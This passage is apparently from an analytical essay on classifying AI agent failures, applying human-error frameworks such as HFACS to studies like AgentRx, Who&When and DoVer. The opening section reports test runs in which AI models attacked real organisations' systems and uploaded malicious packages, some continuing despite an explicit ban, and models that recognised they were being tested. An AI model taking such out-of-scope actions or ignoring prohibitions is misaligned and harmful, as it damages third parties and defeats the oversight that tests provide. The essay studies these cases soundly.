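To call an action a violation, a rater needs evidence that a clear rule applied and that the model took it into account when it acted. The rater can also correct any false belief that could excuse the action and see whether the model stops. This is probably the most useful test because it does not rely on the model's explanation of its own behavior. The table applies this test to the Claude incidents. The last column is an interpretation, since neither Anthropic nor AISI sorted the incidents into these categories.

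| Model and incident | What the researchers changed | What happened | Closest human category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | The model continued much less often | Mistake about what was in scope |
| The unreleased research model broke into other organisations' systems | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | It stopped in every rerun | Mistake, with biased reasoning |
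| Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package | Added evidence that the internet was real | It acknowledged this more often but acted outside the test about as often | Unclear, but closer to a violation |
| Mythos 5 attacked the software project | Added 16 statements about the maintainer and the real internet | It continued in all 25 reruns | Unclear, but closer to a violation |
| The same attack | Also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | It continued in three of 25 reruns | Probably a violation in those three |

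The explicit ban had a much larger effect than the information about harm. The sample is small, however, and three failures in 25 runs give a 95% interval of about 3% to 31% for the failure rate. The ban may have worked because it was a rule or because it was harder to overlook than the other statements. The three failures may not be violations, since the summary contained contradictory statements and the model may have decided that other statements took priority over the ban. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that such limits would normally appear in the user's or developer's instructions.

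All these reruns began partway through a task, so the models may have persisted partly because they were continuing what was already under way. The surroundings in the AISI experiments were simulated, so a model that said so was right. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised the simulation so often.

A model's reasons for stopping can be as informative as its reasons for acting. In a separate test with 100 simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. The two models would look equally safe if only attacks were counted, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were removed. The difference is only suggestive, since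 newer Claude models also more often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

The refund company's engineer could run a smaller version of this experiment by replacing the timeout with the message "Approval refused" and rerunning the agent 20 times. If the agent stopped paying, the original message was probably unclear, and rewording it might be enough. If the agent kept paying, the company would need to block unapproved payments in the software.

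### Wallace and Ross's objection and a reply

Some critics think the human categories rest on too simple a view of people. In *Beyond Human Error*, Wallace and Ross reject the view of the mind as an information processor, which underlies much safety research. The publisher's summary calls this view "hopelessly simplistic" and says it leads to ineffective or misguided remedies. Wallace and Ross also argue that a narrow focus on human error makes investigators overlook social and organisational causes. Still, they built taxonomies for the rail and nuclear industries and consider reliable ones crucial.

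The AISI incident illustrates their concern about causes. AISI had connected the model to the internet with its safeguards off, and Järviniemi and colleagues stress that test environments should prevent harm even when a model tries to cause it. Someone who labels the attack a violation may think only of retraining the model, rather than also fixing the test environment.

Panko describes the distinction between slips, lapses and mistakes as very widely accepted and backed by theory and experiments, though he acknowledges that no complete theory of human error exists. A defender of the categories can add that a simplified theory is still useful if its categories predict something, such as how often people catch their own errors. Allwood's students caught most of their execution errors but only 48% of their errors in choosing a solution method.

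This is a good reply for people, at least where such differences have been measured. It does not yet apply to language models, because we cannot infer from human detection rates whether a model catches its own slips more often than its mistakes. The complaint about neglected causes is easier to answer, since HFACS already has levels for supervision and the organisation.

### Attempts to adapt the human categories

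Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research*, drew partly on Reason's work to sort language models' errors into three layers. Knowledge errors include gaps in terminology, reasoning errors include faulty inferences, and complexity errors arise from long or complicated inputs. Zhao and Liu say they adapted these layers to AI systems and did not try to copy the structure of human thought. They then chose remedies for the most common errors, such as standardising terms for knowledge errors and giving structured prompts for reasoning errors.

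They tested the remedies on four classification tasks.

| Task | Knowledge errors | Reasoning errors | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialties | 58.4% | 39.6% | +11.2 |
| Legal documents | 36.6% | 62.6% | +11.0 |
| Political bias in news | 73.4% | 24.5% | +2.7 |
| Legal case reasoning | 9.0% | 75.3% | −1.6 |

The gains on the first two tasks are substantial, but the layers do not predict them well. Reasoning errors were the most common type in both legal tasks, yet accuracy rose by 11 points in one and fell slightly in the other. The political task had the largest share of knowledge errors but gained only 2.7 points.

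The political result also raises doubts about what the remedies changed. Of 645 articles, the number wrongly labelled as biased fell from 95 to 40, but the accuracy figures imply that the number of biased articles the model missed rose from about 44 to 81. The model may have become more reluctant to call an article biased without getting better at recognising bias.

These results compare models with and without the chosen remedies. They do not show whether matching a remedy to its layer helped, because that would require giving some errors a remedy meant for another layer. The main results measure accuracy, not whether independent raters would agree on an error's layer.

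*OntoPret* (2025) keeps Reason's categories, including slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, much closer to their original form. However, it uses them to help a machine interpret what people do, so that the machine can respond differently to an accidental slip and a deliberate shortcut. It therefore does not test whether the categories work for a language model's own failures.

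## Separating the symptom from the cause

Suppose the refund agent tries to look up an order and the call fails. In one run, the customer gave no order number, so the agent invented one and the order service rejected it. In another, the number was right but the service was down. In a third, the customer database returned only half of the order number, no software checked the reply, and the agent passed that half to the order service.

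All three runs have the same *symptom*, a failed lookup. They differ in their *mechanism*, the process that produced the symptom, and in their *cause*, a condition whose change would have prevented it.

| Symptom | Mechanism | Cause | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed lookup | The agent invented an order number | Nothing made the agent ask for a missing number | Reject numbers that appear nowhere in the trace, and have the agent ask the customer |
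| Failed lookup | The order service did not answer | The service had no backup | Add a backup, or retry later |
| Failed lookup | The agent copied an incomplete number | The software accepted malformed replies | Check each reply and request it again if it is incomplete |

Retrying may get past a short outage, but the service will reject an invented number every time. A rule that rejects numbers missing from the trace would stop the invented number but not the half number, because the half number appeared in the database's reply.

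A taxonomy might list "failed tool call", "invented information" and "service outage" together. Careful wording can't make these categories mutually exclusive, because a symptom and its cause occur in the same run. The first run is both a failed tool call and a case of invented information, and two raters who label it differently may agree completely about what happened. A priority rule would make their labels match, but the counts would then depend on the rule, as they did in Beesetty's study.

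### Coding on separate axes

A builder can avoid this problem by asking raters separate questions about the symptom, the mechanism and the cause. Raters then choose only between categories of the same kind. A rater who can see that a lookup failed but not why can record the symptom and enter "unknown" for the cause.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 agent projects. They coded each fault on separate axes for fault type, symptom and root cause. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in outside software that a project relied on (21.9%). Li and colleagues' taxonomy of agentic workflows also uses separate axes.

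Separate axes let researchers measure which symptoms and causes occur together. Shah and colleagues, for example, calculated how often faults with a given symptom had a given root cause. If 30 of the refund company's 40 failed lookups (75%) came from outages, an engineer with a new failed lookup could sensibly check the service first. Researchers could not calculate this figure from a single list that gave each run one label. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such associations do not establish causality.

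Their evidence about causes is still better than a reader's guess, because they could examine the code changes that developers accepted as fixes. But a fix shows only that the developers found one change good enough, and a different change might also have worked.

### AgentRx and the first unrecovered failure

In *AgentRx*, a Microsoft Research study, annotators chose one step in each failed run and gave that step a single label. They studied 170 runs:

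- 39 came from the retail tasks in τ-bench.
- 42 came from Flash, which diagnoses faults in cloud services.
- 44 came from Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and reads files.
- 45 came from the collections behind MAST and Who&When, an earlier dataset of agent failures.

The annotators first marked every point where an agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome. They then looked for the *critical failure*, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. Marking everything first matters most in long runs, where someone looking for a single error would have many to choose from. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, nearly seven each.

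This procedure would settle the engineers' dispute about the unapproved $240 refund. The timeout was a failure, but the agent could still have waited or passed the case to a person, so the critical failure was the payment. The timeout would stay on the list of other failures.

The taxonomy has nine categories. The published percentages imply the following counts, which cover 169 of the 170 runs.

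| Category | What it covers | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent reasons wrongly from a tool's result | 52 |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent departs from a correct plan or instruction | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacks information that it needs | 21 |
| Invention of new information | The agent relies on something that no source supports | 17 |
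| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstands the goal and plans for the wrong one | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocks the agent | 10 |
| System failure | The agent cannot reach a tool or service | 8 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user wants | 6 |
| Invalid invocation | The agent sends a malformed tool call | 1 |

A checklist of yes-or-no questions helps raters separate neighbouring categories. Before labelling a failure "invalid invocation", the rater checks that the agent made a tool call, that the software reported a malformed request, and that neither an outage nor an access restriction was the main problem.

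The list still mixes symptoms with causes. "Invalid invocation" describes a visible error, "invention of new information" describes a mechanism, and "system failure" often describes a condition outside the agent. If the order service rejected the agent's invented number as malformed, the run would satisfy the checklists for both invalid invocation and invention. The half number would also satisfy the checklist for invalid invocation, although it needs a different fix. The overlap had little effect on the study's counts because only one critical failure was an invalid invocation, but it could matter to a company whose agents make many malformed calls.

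The kappa of 0.89 comes from 30 runs that three annotators labelled independently, and it implies that each pair disagreed about only two or three of them. All 30 came from the three systems that the researchers had used to build the taxonomy, and none of the critical failures in those systems was an invalid invocation. The other 45 runs are a better test of coverage, because the annotators labelled them after freezing the definitions and found a category for at least 44. But the kappa doesn't include these runs, so it is weak evidence that raters would agree on new systems.

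#### Checking runs against constraints

Annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on a typical run, so the researchers also built a program to do the annotation. It uses a language model to write constraints, some based on the tools' specifications and any written policy, and others based on the run so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. For the refund agent, the condition might be "this step pays more than $200" and the test "an approval for this order appears earlier in the trace".

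Some tests are ordinary code, while others need a language model. In one run, an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, and the program checked the number by recounting them from the tool's reply. The program logs each violation with its evidence. An LLM judge then reads the run alongside this log, the checklist or both, and chooses the critical step and its category.

The table compares the program with a judge that saw only the run and the category definitions. GPT-5 was the model in both cases.

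| Source of runs | Median steps | Correct step: judge alone | Correct step: program | Correct category: judge alone | Correct category: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| MAST and Who&When | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

The program's figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best results from several configurations the researchers tried on the same runs. The 82.5% for Flash came from adding the checklist without constraint evidence. Flash runs are also so short that a judge has few steps to choose from.

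The program did badly on some categories. Under-specified user intent accounted for 13 of the 39 τ-bench failures, more than any other category. With the checklist, the judge labelled none of these 13 correctly, whether or not it also had the constraint evidence.

Some of its errors came from confusing a symptom with a cause. In a Magentic-One run, the lead agent planned as if the team had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. The judge instead attributed the failure to a safety policy that blocked the run much later, at step 51. In a Flash run, a database query failed because the service was faulty, but most of the logged violations concerned how the agent had made the query.

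### Which step counts as decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had a different target step. Their Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. If *Z* is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, step *t* is a *decisive error* when

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

When correcting any one of several steps would have saved the run, the target is the earliest of them. *AgentRx* instead defines the critical failure as the first one that the agent did not recover from.

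A symptom and its cause can be many steps apart. In one Magentic-One run, the browsing agent could not open some documents, and Who&When marks this failure, at step 3, as the error. The agent in charge then turned to a file-reading agent, which downloaded a PDF but tried to read it from a location that did not exist. *AgentRx* marks this second error, at step 33, because the system had recovered from the first. Each label could be right under its own definition. If the browsing agent had opened the documents, the run might never have reached the second error.

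Zhang and colleagues' definition also assumes that every later step is adjusted to be correct. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in most runs, even if the agent would have recovered from it. *HPFA* (2026) avoids this assumption by having the model regenerate the later steps after a correction, so those steps can still contain mistakes.

Three experts assigned the Who&When labels by reading the logs, without trying out corrections. Under their guidelines, they had to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, which need not be the earliest decisive mistake. They had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

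In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of these runs and considered the labels for 14 uncertain. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own possible error. In seven of the 14, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 identified the labelled step in 53% of the other 15 runs but in only 7% of the uncertain ones.

Low scores on Who&When therefore partly reflect its labels. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried found 14.2% of the labelled steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that ErrorProbe, a newer method, used with GPT-4o, found 39% in automatically generated systems and 22% in Magentic-One. ErrorProbe clearly matches the experts' labels better, but this is weaker evidence that it finds causes better.

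Using models as annotators doesn't solve the problem. In *ReCast* (2026), three LLM judges voted on which step was the root cause in each of 1,496 failed runs, and all three agreed on 766. Even a unanimous vote shows only that the judges interpreted the run the same way.

### Changing the step and rerunning

A more direct test is to change the labelled step, rerun the agent from that point and see whether it succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that any claim about why an agent failed should have this kind of evidence. They had two LLM coders examine 41 papers on failure analysis. One coder found a single paper that restored an agent's working state partway through a run and continued from there, and the other found three.

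A rerun can also succeed by chance, because the language model's output and actions may vary between runs, as may the responses of outside services. If the refund agent succeeds in 10% of reruns whatever the engineer changes, the chance of at least one success in three reruns is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%.

*CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements for that step leads to success. With three replacements per step, each with a 10% chance of succeeding by chance, this rule would wrongly blame 27% of harmless steps, or about five in 20. Requiring two successes out of three would reduce that to about 3%.

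#### Repair or luck

*Repair or Resample?* (August 2026) measured how often reruns succeed without a specific repair. The researchers gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent frameworks and collected 536 failures from the 600 runs. Their software recorded each exchange with the model and the tools. During a replay, it kept the earlier steps the same by returning the recorded results up to a chosen step, then let the agents continue live. A full rerun could change all of those earlier steps.

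They also took 54 tasks that had succeeded and reran each one three times with the model's randomness setting at zero. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A single success or failure after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change caused it.

The researchers then tried several ways of repairing the 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
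|---|---|---|
| Change a suspicious step, with advice based on its symptoms | 1 | 20.15% |
| Rerun the whole task | 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with general criticism of the failed answer | 3 | 3.73% |
| Change a random step, with general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Change the last step, with general advice | 1 | 1.31% |

The random-step method is the most useful comparison because it also allowed one attempt from a replayed run. The suspicious-step method repaired more than five times as many failures, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the suspicious-step advice described the symptoms and evidence, while the random-step advice was only to check the task and correct any issue. The improvement could come from choosing a better step, giving better advice, or both. Giving the specific advice at random steps would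 help separate these effects.

The experiment also doesn't test the human labels, because an automatic detector chose the suspicious steps. And an accepted answer doesn't always mean that the agents fixed the failure. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. In a full rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but their output stated that they had relied on general historical patterns because they lacked the observations.

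Three annotators independently labelled all 536 failures, and a fourth made the final decisions. All three chose the same main category for 85.6% of failures and the same step for 73.9%, but gave the same complete answer, including every category that applied, for only 39.2%. Separate questions give annotators more ways to disagree, so builders should report agreement for each question as well as for the whole answer.

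Annotators agreed least on "repeated or stalled progress", with a kappa of 0.374. An agent that keeps calling a broken service is repeating itself, but it also has an unresolved runtime problem, which is another of the four categories. The published figures imply that the three annotators marked repeated or stalled progress in about 21% of runs on average. It appears in 54% of runs in the final labels, so that count depends heavily on the fourth annotator's interpretation.

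#### Testing a particular explanation

Ma and colleagues built DoVer to test individual explanations of a failure. The program proposes which step was faulty, edits the plan or instruction at that point, and reruns the agents three times. If at least two runs succeed, it counts the explanation as supported. If the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but make little or no further progress, it counts the explanation as refuted. Most other results are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edit.

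The tests supported 16 of 99 explanations for failures on one set of research tasks, partly supported five, refuted 21 and were inconclusive for the other 57. In one refuted case, the program had attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. The agent was told to open the file again and did, but the task still failed.

Ma and colleagues also compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and try to improve it. Neither method repaired any of the 26 failed tasks in this set. That comparison favours editing a run partway through, but it doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded if rerun from the same point without an edit.

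Reruns are harder to interpret when several steps lead up to a failure. Jaineet Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that redoing an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later one. An irrelevant early step can therefore appear to matter. Shah's program reruns the agent many times from each step and chooses the latest step where a new decision still clearly changes the failure rate.

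Two steps can also cause a failure jointly. Suppose the refund agent pays wrongly only if it both misreads the timeout and loses track of the $200 rule. Suppose also that each error recurs independently in 30% of reruns. Redoing either step alone lowers the chance of a wrong payment from 100% to 30%, a fall of 70 points. Redoing both lowers it to 9%, a fall of 91 points. The two separate effects add up to 140 points, which is more than the effect of redoing both.

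The Shapley value divides a joint effect by averaging each step's contribution over the possible orders. Redoing a step first lowers the risk by 70 points, from 100% to 30%, and redoing it second lowers it by 21, from 30% to 9%. Each step is therefore credited with the average, 45.5 points, and the two credits add up to the total reduction of 91. In a simulated case with the same probabilities, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points. This supports the calculation, but real agents rarely have such simple and well-known causes.

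#### Restoring the original situation

An intervention test also has to restore the situation in which the agent failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies from each point. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies behaved like each other at all 24 points but differed from the original run at nine. When tools failed 20% of the time, the copies differed from the original run at 20 points. The saved state omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed the differences.

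Checking only whether the copies agreed would therefore have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final outcomes never changed, so it doesn't show how much such errors affect tests of real agents.

Actions with effects outside the trace cause a similar difficulty. If the refund agent has already sent the money, replacing the timeout message with an approval does not return it. Rerunning from that point would test how the agent responds to a different message, not what would have happened if the approval had arrived before the payment.

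### Where the search for a cause stops

Accident researchers often object that a "root cause" is only the point where the investigator chose to stop. In the refund case, the approval request may have timed out because the service was overloaded, which may have happened because nobody added capacity before a sale. The payment software also let the agent pay without an approval code. Changing any of these conditions might have prevented the unapproved payment.

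Even with intervention tests, researchers must still choose where to stop when tracing a failure to its cause. Zhang and colleagues chose the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed, while Shah chose the latest step at which a new decision still helps. Both rules are reasonable, but they can pick different steps in the same run. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, which is good evidence that many failures have no single root cause.

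Although an investigator may choose where to stop, some explanations are still better than others, because a proposed cause can fail a test, as 21 of the 99 explanations did. A successful test with proper controls supports the claim that a specific change, made at a specific point, makes the failure less likely under the conditions tested. It cannot show that the change was the only possible remedy or the best one.

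The test is also limited to conditions the researchers can change. DoVer could edit only messages and plans, so it could not help a browsing agent that had no command for scrolling to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added a scrolling command and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive. With a taxonomy that classified only the agents' decisions, the researchers could easily have attributed the browsing agent's failure to not following instructions.

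Knowing the step where an agent failed is of limited use without knowing why it failed. *BenchTrace* (2026) examined whether agents that correctly analysed a failure went on to avoid it. Agents avoided failures significantly more often when they correctly detected the failure, located the step and diagnosed the reason. Correctly locating the step was not enough on its own and was associated with less success.

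A practical rule for a company is to stop tracing causes at a condition it can change, and the codebook should include this rule. For the same refund, the approval service team might record insufficient capacity, while the payment software team might record the missing approval check. Both could be right, so a study of agreement should count their answers as a disagreement only if both teams had the same stopping rule.

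## Whether a taxonomy helps prevent failures

A British train company recorded 169 signals passed at danger over five years and asked for help explaining them. Ross and Plunkett describe how sorting the incidents by type of train made the Class 156, a modern diesel train, look faulty, because it had an unusually high number for the distance it travelled. The train probably wasn't faulty, even though every incident could be sorted this way and raters would almost never disagree about the type of train.

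Drivers in focus groups could not say what was wrong with the Class 156 trains, and some praised their brakes. One then remarked that these trains were "used more on the quite monotonous routes", and others agreed that they found it harder to pay attention there. The company's records partly supported this. Incidents with the Class 156 more often involved starting against a red signal than running up to one and sliding past it. The company's defensive-driving course, however, dealt mainly with overshooting.

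The company therefore reviewed shifts and station procedures instead of altering the trains, which might have been expensive. Ross and Plunkett wrote before any results were available. Monotony is not the only explanation, because a train that stops often has more chances per mile to start against a red signal. Even so, "starting" and "overshooting" are better categories than train type because they separate errors that need different remedies.

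A taxonomy is useful in this sense if it leads to better decisions about what to fix. That is narrower than the utility that aviation researchers ask for, which also covers communication and acceptance. Evidence of usefulness comes in three grades:

- **Association:** a category is more common in failed runs than in successful ones.
- **Prediction:** someone can recognise the category early enough to expect a failure before it happens.
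- **Repair:** fixes chosen with the taxonomy reduce failures by more than fixes chosen without it.

The only direct test of a taxonomy's usefulness is whether the repairs it suggests prevent failures. For example, Class 156 trains were associated with passing signals at danger, but altering the trains would probably have wasted money.

Ross and Plunkett also describe a way to monitor how often a category occurs over time. Researchers coded 551 confidential reports that railway staff had made over 40 weeks, and estimated what share normally concerned fatigue. They then drew a control chart, which flags a week when a count that high or higher would have a probability below 5% under normal conditions. For example, if 5% of reports normally concern fatigue, three or more fatigue reports in a week with 12 reports would occur about 2% of the time, so three would trigger a warning. If the normal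 share is 10%, three or more would occur about 11% of the time, so three would not trigger one.

Over 64 weeks the chart showed one warning, in April 2001, during Easter week and two weeks after the clocks changed. The warning is a good reason to look at the rosters, but chance could produce up to about three warnings in 64 weeks. The chart may be more useful for helping managers avoid reacting to ordinary variation. It also depends on consistent coding, as any count does.

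### HFACS and accident rates

The strongest before-and-after evidence for HFACS comes from the US Navy's centre for advanced air combat training at Fallon. In 1998 the centre had a spike in Class A mishaps, the most severe class and the usual measure of safety according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Aviation Safety*. The Navy reviewed earlier mishaps with HFACS and then introduced a broad risk management plan. *Carrier air wing mishap reduction using a human factors classification system* (Belland, Olsen and Lawry, 2010) compares mishaps per flying hour in the ten years before the plan and the ten years after. The rate fell by 84% at Fallon and by 21% in the fleet, though the fleet's drop was not statistically significant.

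The comparison with the fleet is important because military flying had been getting safer for decades. The Class A rate fell from about 4.3 to 1.5 per 100,000 flying hours between 1975 and 1995, according to *Military Aircraft Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO. At that pace, the average rate over ten years would be about 41% lower than over the previous ten, even without a new programme. Fallon's rate fell by 84% and the fleet's by 21%, so Fallon's improved far more than the general trend would explain.

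A centre that acts after an unusually bad year will also tend to improve by chance, and the fleet comparison does not correct for this. But one bad year has a limited effect on a ten-year average. If the other nine years were as safe as the years after the plan, the bad year would have needed a rate more than 50 times the later one to produce an 84% fall by itself. Chance probably explains some of the improvement but not all of it.

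The study is good evidence for the programme but weak evidence for the HFACS taxonomy. The plan had many other parts, and no similar centre introduced the same risk management without the HFACS review.

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Shappell, 2005) gives a clearer example of a category guiding the choice of fixes. The Navy and Marine Corps compared the share of their human-error mishaps that involved violations with the shares in the Army and the Air Force. Planners then scored possible remedies on feasibility, acceptability, cost, effectiveness and sustainability. Better weather displays scored 1 for cost and 2 for effectiveness, while holding aviators accountable scored 5 for both. The initial strategy was to improve accountability, professionalism, rule enforcement and supervision of detachments.

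Those choices make sense because a better display does little to stop a pilot from ignoring a rule. But Shappell's before-and-after chart compares the later share of violations only with the Navy's earlier average. Without later figures for the Army and the Air Force, a change that occurred across all the services would look like an effect of the programme.

A category's share of mishaps can also mislead on its own. If 30 of 100 mishaps involve violations and 50 mishaps of other kinds are added, the share drops from 30% to 20% although no violation has been prevented. Conversely, a share can rise while mishaps of that kind decline. Shappell and Wiegmann, in *Upon Closer Inspection...U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps 1977-1992*, found that naval aviation mishaps due to human factors declined between 1977 and 1992, but more slowly than mechanical and environmental ones. Human error's share of mishaps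 would therefore have grown.

Results from civil aviation are less encouraging. In *Developing a Methodology for Assessing Safety Programs Targeting Human Error in Aviation*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2006) found little evidence that safety programmes had affected any particular type of aircrew error. The percentages of accidents involving skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors and violations had stayed fairly stable since 1990. They think this is probably because no programme had a lasting effect, though the percentages would also have stayed the same if programmes had reduced every type equally. Nobody had used HFACS to plan these programmes, so their results aren't evidence against prevention guided by it.

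The same report shows that a taxonomy can reveal gaps in safety spending. In an earlier study, raters used the HFACS categories to assess safety technologies that NASA was developing. They expected nearly half of the technologies to have no effect on aircrew error. Only one mainly targeted skill-based errors, the most common type, and none mainly targeted violations.

Shappell and Wiegmann were surprised by how few of accident investigators' recommendations were aimed directly at aircrew. Of 872 recommendations, 11% concerned training and 23% concerned the design or repair of equipment. This may be reasonable, because the category of an error doesn't determine who or what should change. A design change can prevent a human error better than training can, as when a railway moves a badly placed signal.

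Some studies measure only whether people can use the categories. *A novel approach to patient safety education* reports on a 90-minute HFACS workshop for medical students in Taiwan. The students identified an average of 5.5 human factors before the workshop and 36.7 after it. The study had no untrained comparison group, and a longer list is not necessarily more useful for preventing accidents.

### Categories that separate failed runs from successful ones

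Most of the evidence for language models is correlational. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Incorrect verification, in which an agent checks its work inadequately, was much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. But Cemri and colleagues had found only a small difference in this category for two systems that write software.

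| Model or system | Successful runs with incorrect verification | Failed runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, diagnosing faults | 14% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2, diagnosing faults | 43% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, diagnosing faults | 50% | 94% |
| ChatDev, writing software | 20% | 25% |
| MetaGPT, writing software | 17% | 28% |

The tasks may explain the difference, since a wrong diagnosis is hard to notice without a careful check. Or the label may partly restate the outcome. If an agent checks a wrong diagnosis and accepts it, a judge who knows the diagnosis was wrong can infer that the check was inadequate. Cemri and colleagues hid the outcome from their judge, so their smaller gaps are easier to interpret.

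A label can be much more common in failed runs than in successful ones and still be a poor warning of failure. If 20 of 100 runs fail and Gemini's percentages apply, about 13 failed runs and 11 successful ones would have the label. Someone who stopped every labelled run would stop almost as many good runs as bad ones.

Step repetition separates failed runs from successful ones less well. It appeared in 71% of Gemini's failed runs and 59% of its successful ones. Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. Step repetition is also the most common failure in MAST's own data, so a developer who addressed failures in order of frequency would start with a behaviour that also occurs in many successful runs.

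Small samples can make a category look more serious than it is. Cemri and colleagues describe two failure modes, failing to recognise when to stop and withholding information, as critical because they appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. The percentages imply 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT. Withholding information occurred in one run of each system. Because most runs failed, there was about a 40% chance that both cases would be in failed runs even if withholding information had no effect on the outcome. Failing to recognise when to stop occurred in two runs of each system, and the equivalent chance that all four would be in failed runs was about 15%.

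### Communication failures in debates between agents

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Pitre and colleagues, has evidence on both association and prediction. In the debates it studies, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for up to five rounds. The taxonomy covers errors such as premature consensus, in which the agents agree before checking the answer.

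Researchers tested a taxonomy's coverage by asking three annotators to describe the errors in 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy. The researchers then matched these descriptions to its categories, and found a fine-grained category for 93.4% of the errors and a broad one for 98.1%. This is a better test than showing annotators the categories first, which might limit what they look for. But a category can describe an error well without helping to prevent it.

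The 500 successful debates were meant as a comparison to show which errors matter. Premature consensus, like the persistent wrong framing described earlier, was far more common in failed debates (71%) than in successful ones (20%). However, a language model labelled the two groups under different instructions. The prompt for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while for successful debates the model was not told the outcome and was allowed to report that there were no errors. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large differences between the groups.

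Their early-warning experiment suggests that this caution may not go far enough. It used 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. An annotator who did not know the outcomes checked every debate for three kinds of error, which appeared almost equally often in the correct and incorrect debates.

The two analyses did not use identical definitions, and the contrast set did not match debates by question. Hard questions could produce both more premature agreement and more wrong answers, even if the agreement did no harm. Still, the even split is a strong reason to doubt that premature consensus is as damaging as the 71% and 20% figures suggest.

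The early-warning models predict whether one of these errors will begin in the next round. They use 40 measurements, such as how many agents disagree, how many have changed their answers and their stated confidence, but do not use the text of the messages. Pitre and colleagues tested each pair of debates with a model trained on the other pairs.

| Error predicted | Warnings that were right | Errors caught | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of never warning |
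|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Failed recovery after an agent answers "unknown" | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

The last error is easy to anticipate because an agent has to answer "unknown" first. A rule that gave a warning whenever an agent gave that answer caught 92% of the errors, and 74% of its warnings were right. Overall, it did about as well as the trained model. For failed recovery after disagreement, the model was only three percentage points more accurate than never giving a warning.

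These figures measure how well the models predict errors. If the errors are about as common in debates that end in right answers as in those that end in wrong ones, predicting them does little to predict wrong answers. Pitre and colleagues recommend responding to warnings, for example by checking the evidence before the agents agree, but they did not interrupt any debates to test this.

They did compare different designs on the same questions, which comes closer to testing a repair. Giving agents retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Yet errors in using tools and evidence were about equally common in successful and failed debates, at 39% and 38%. Ranking problems by how much their frequency differed between the two groups would have put these errors near the bottom.

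Adding a supervisor made the agents switch between answers less often but did not detectably reduce failures overall. Switching had looked like a promising target because it was twice as common in failed debates. But it may be a sign that the question is difficult, in which case stopping it would only make the agents stick to a wrong answer.

### The repairs to ChatDev

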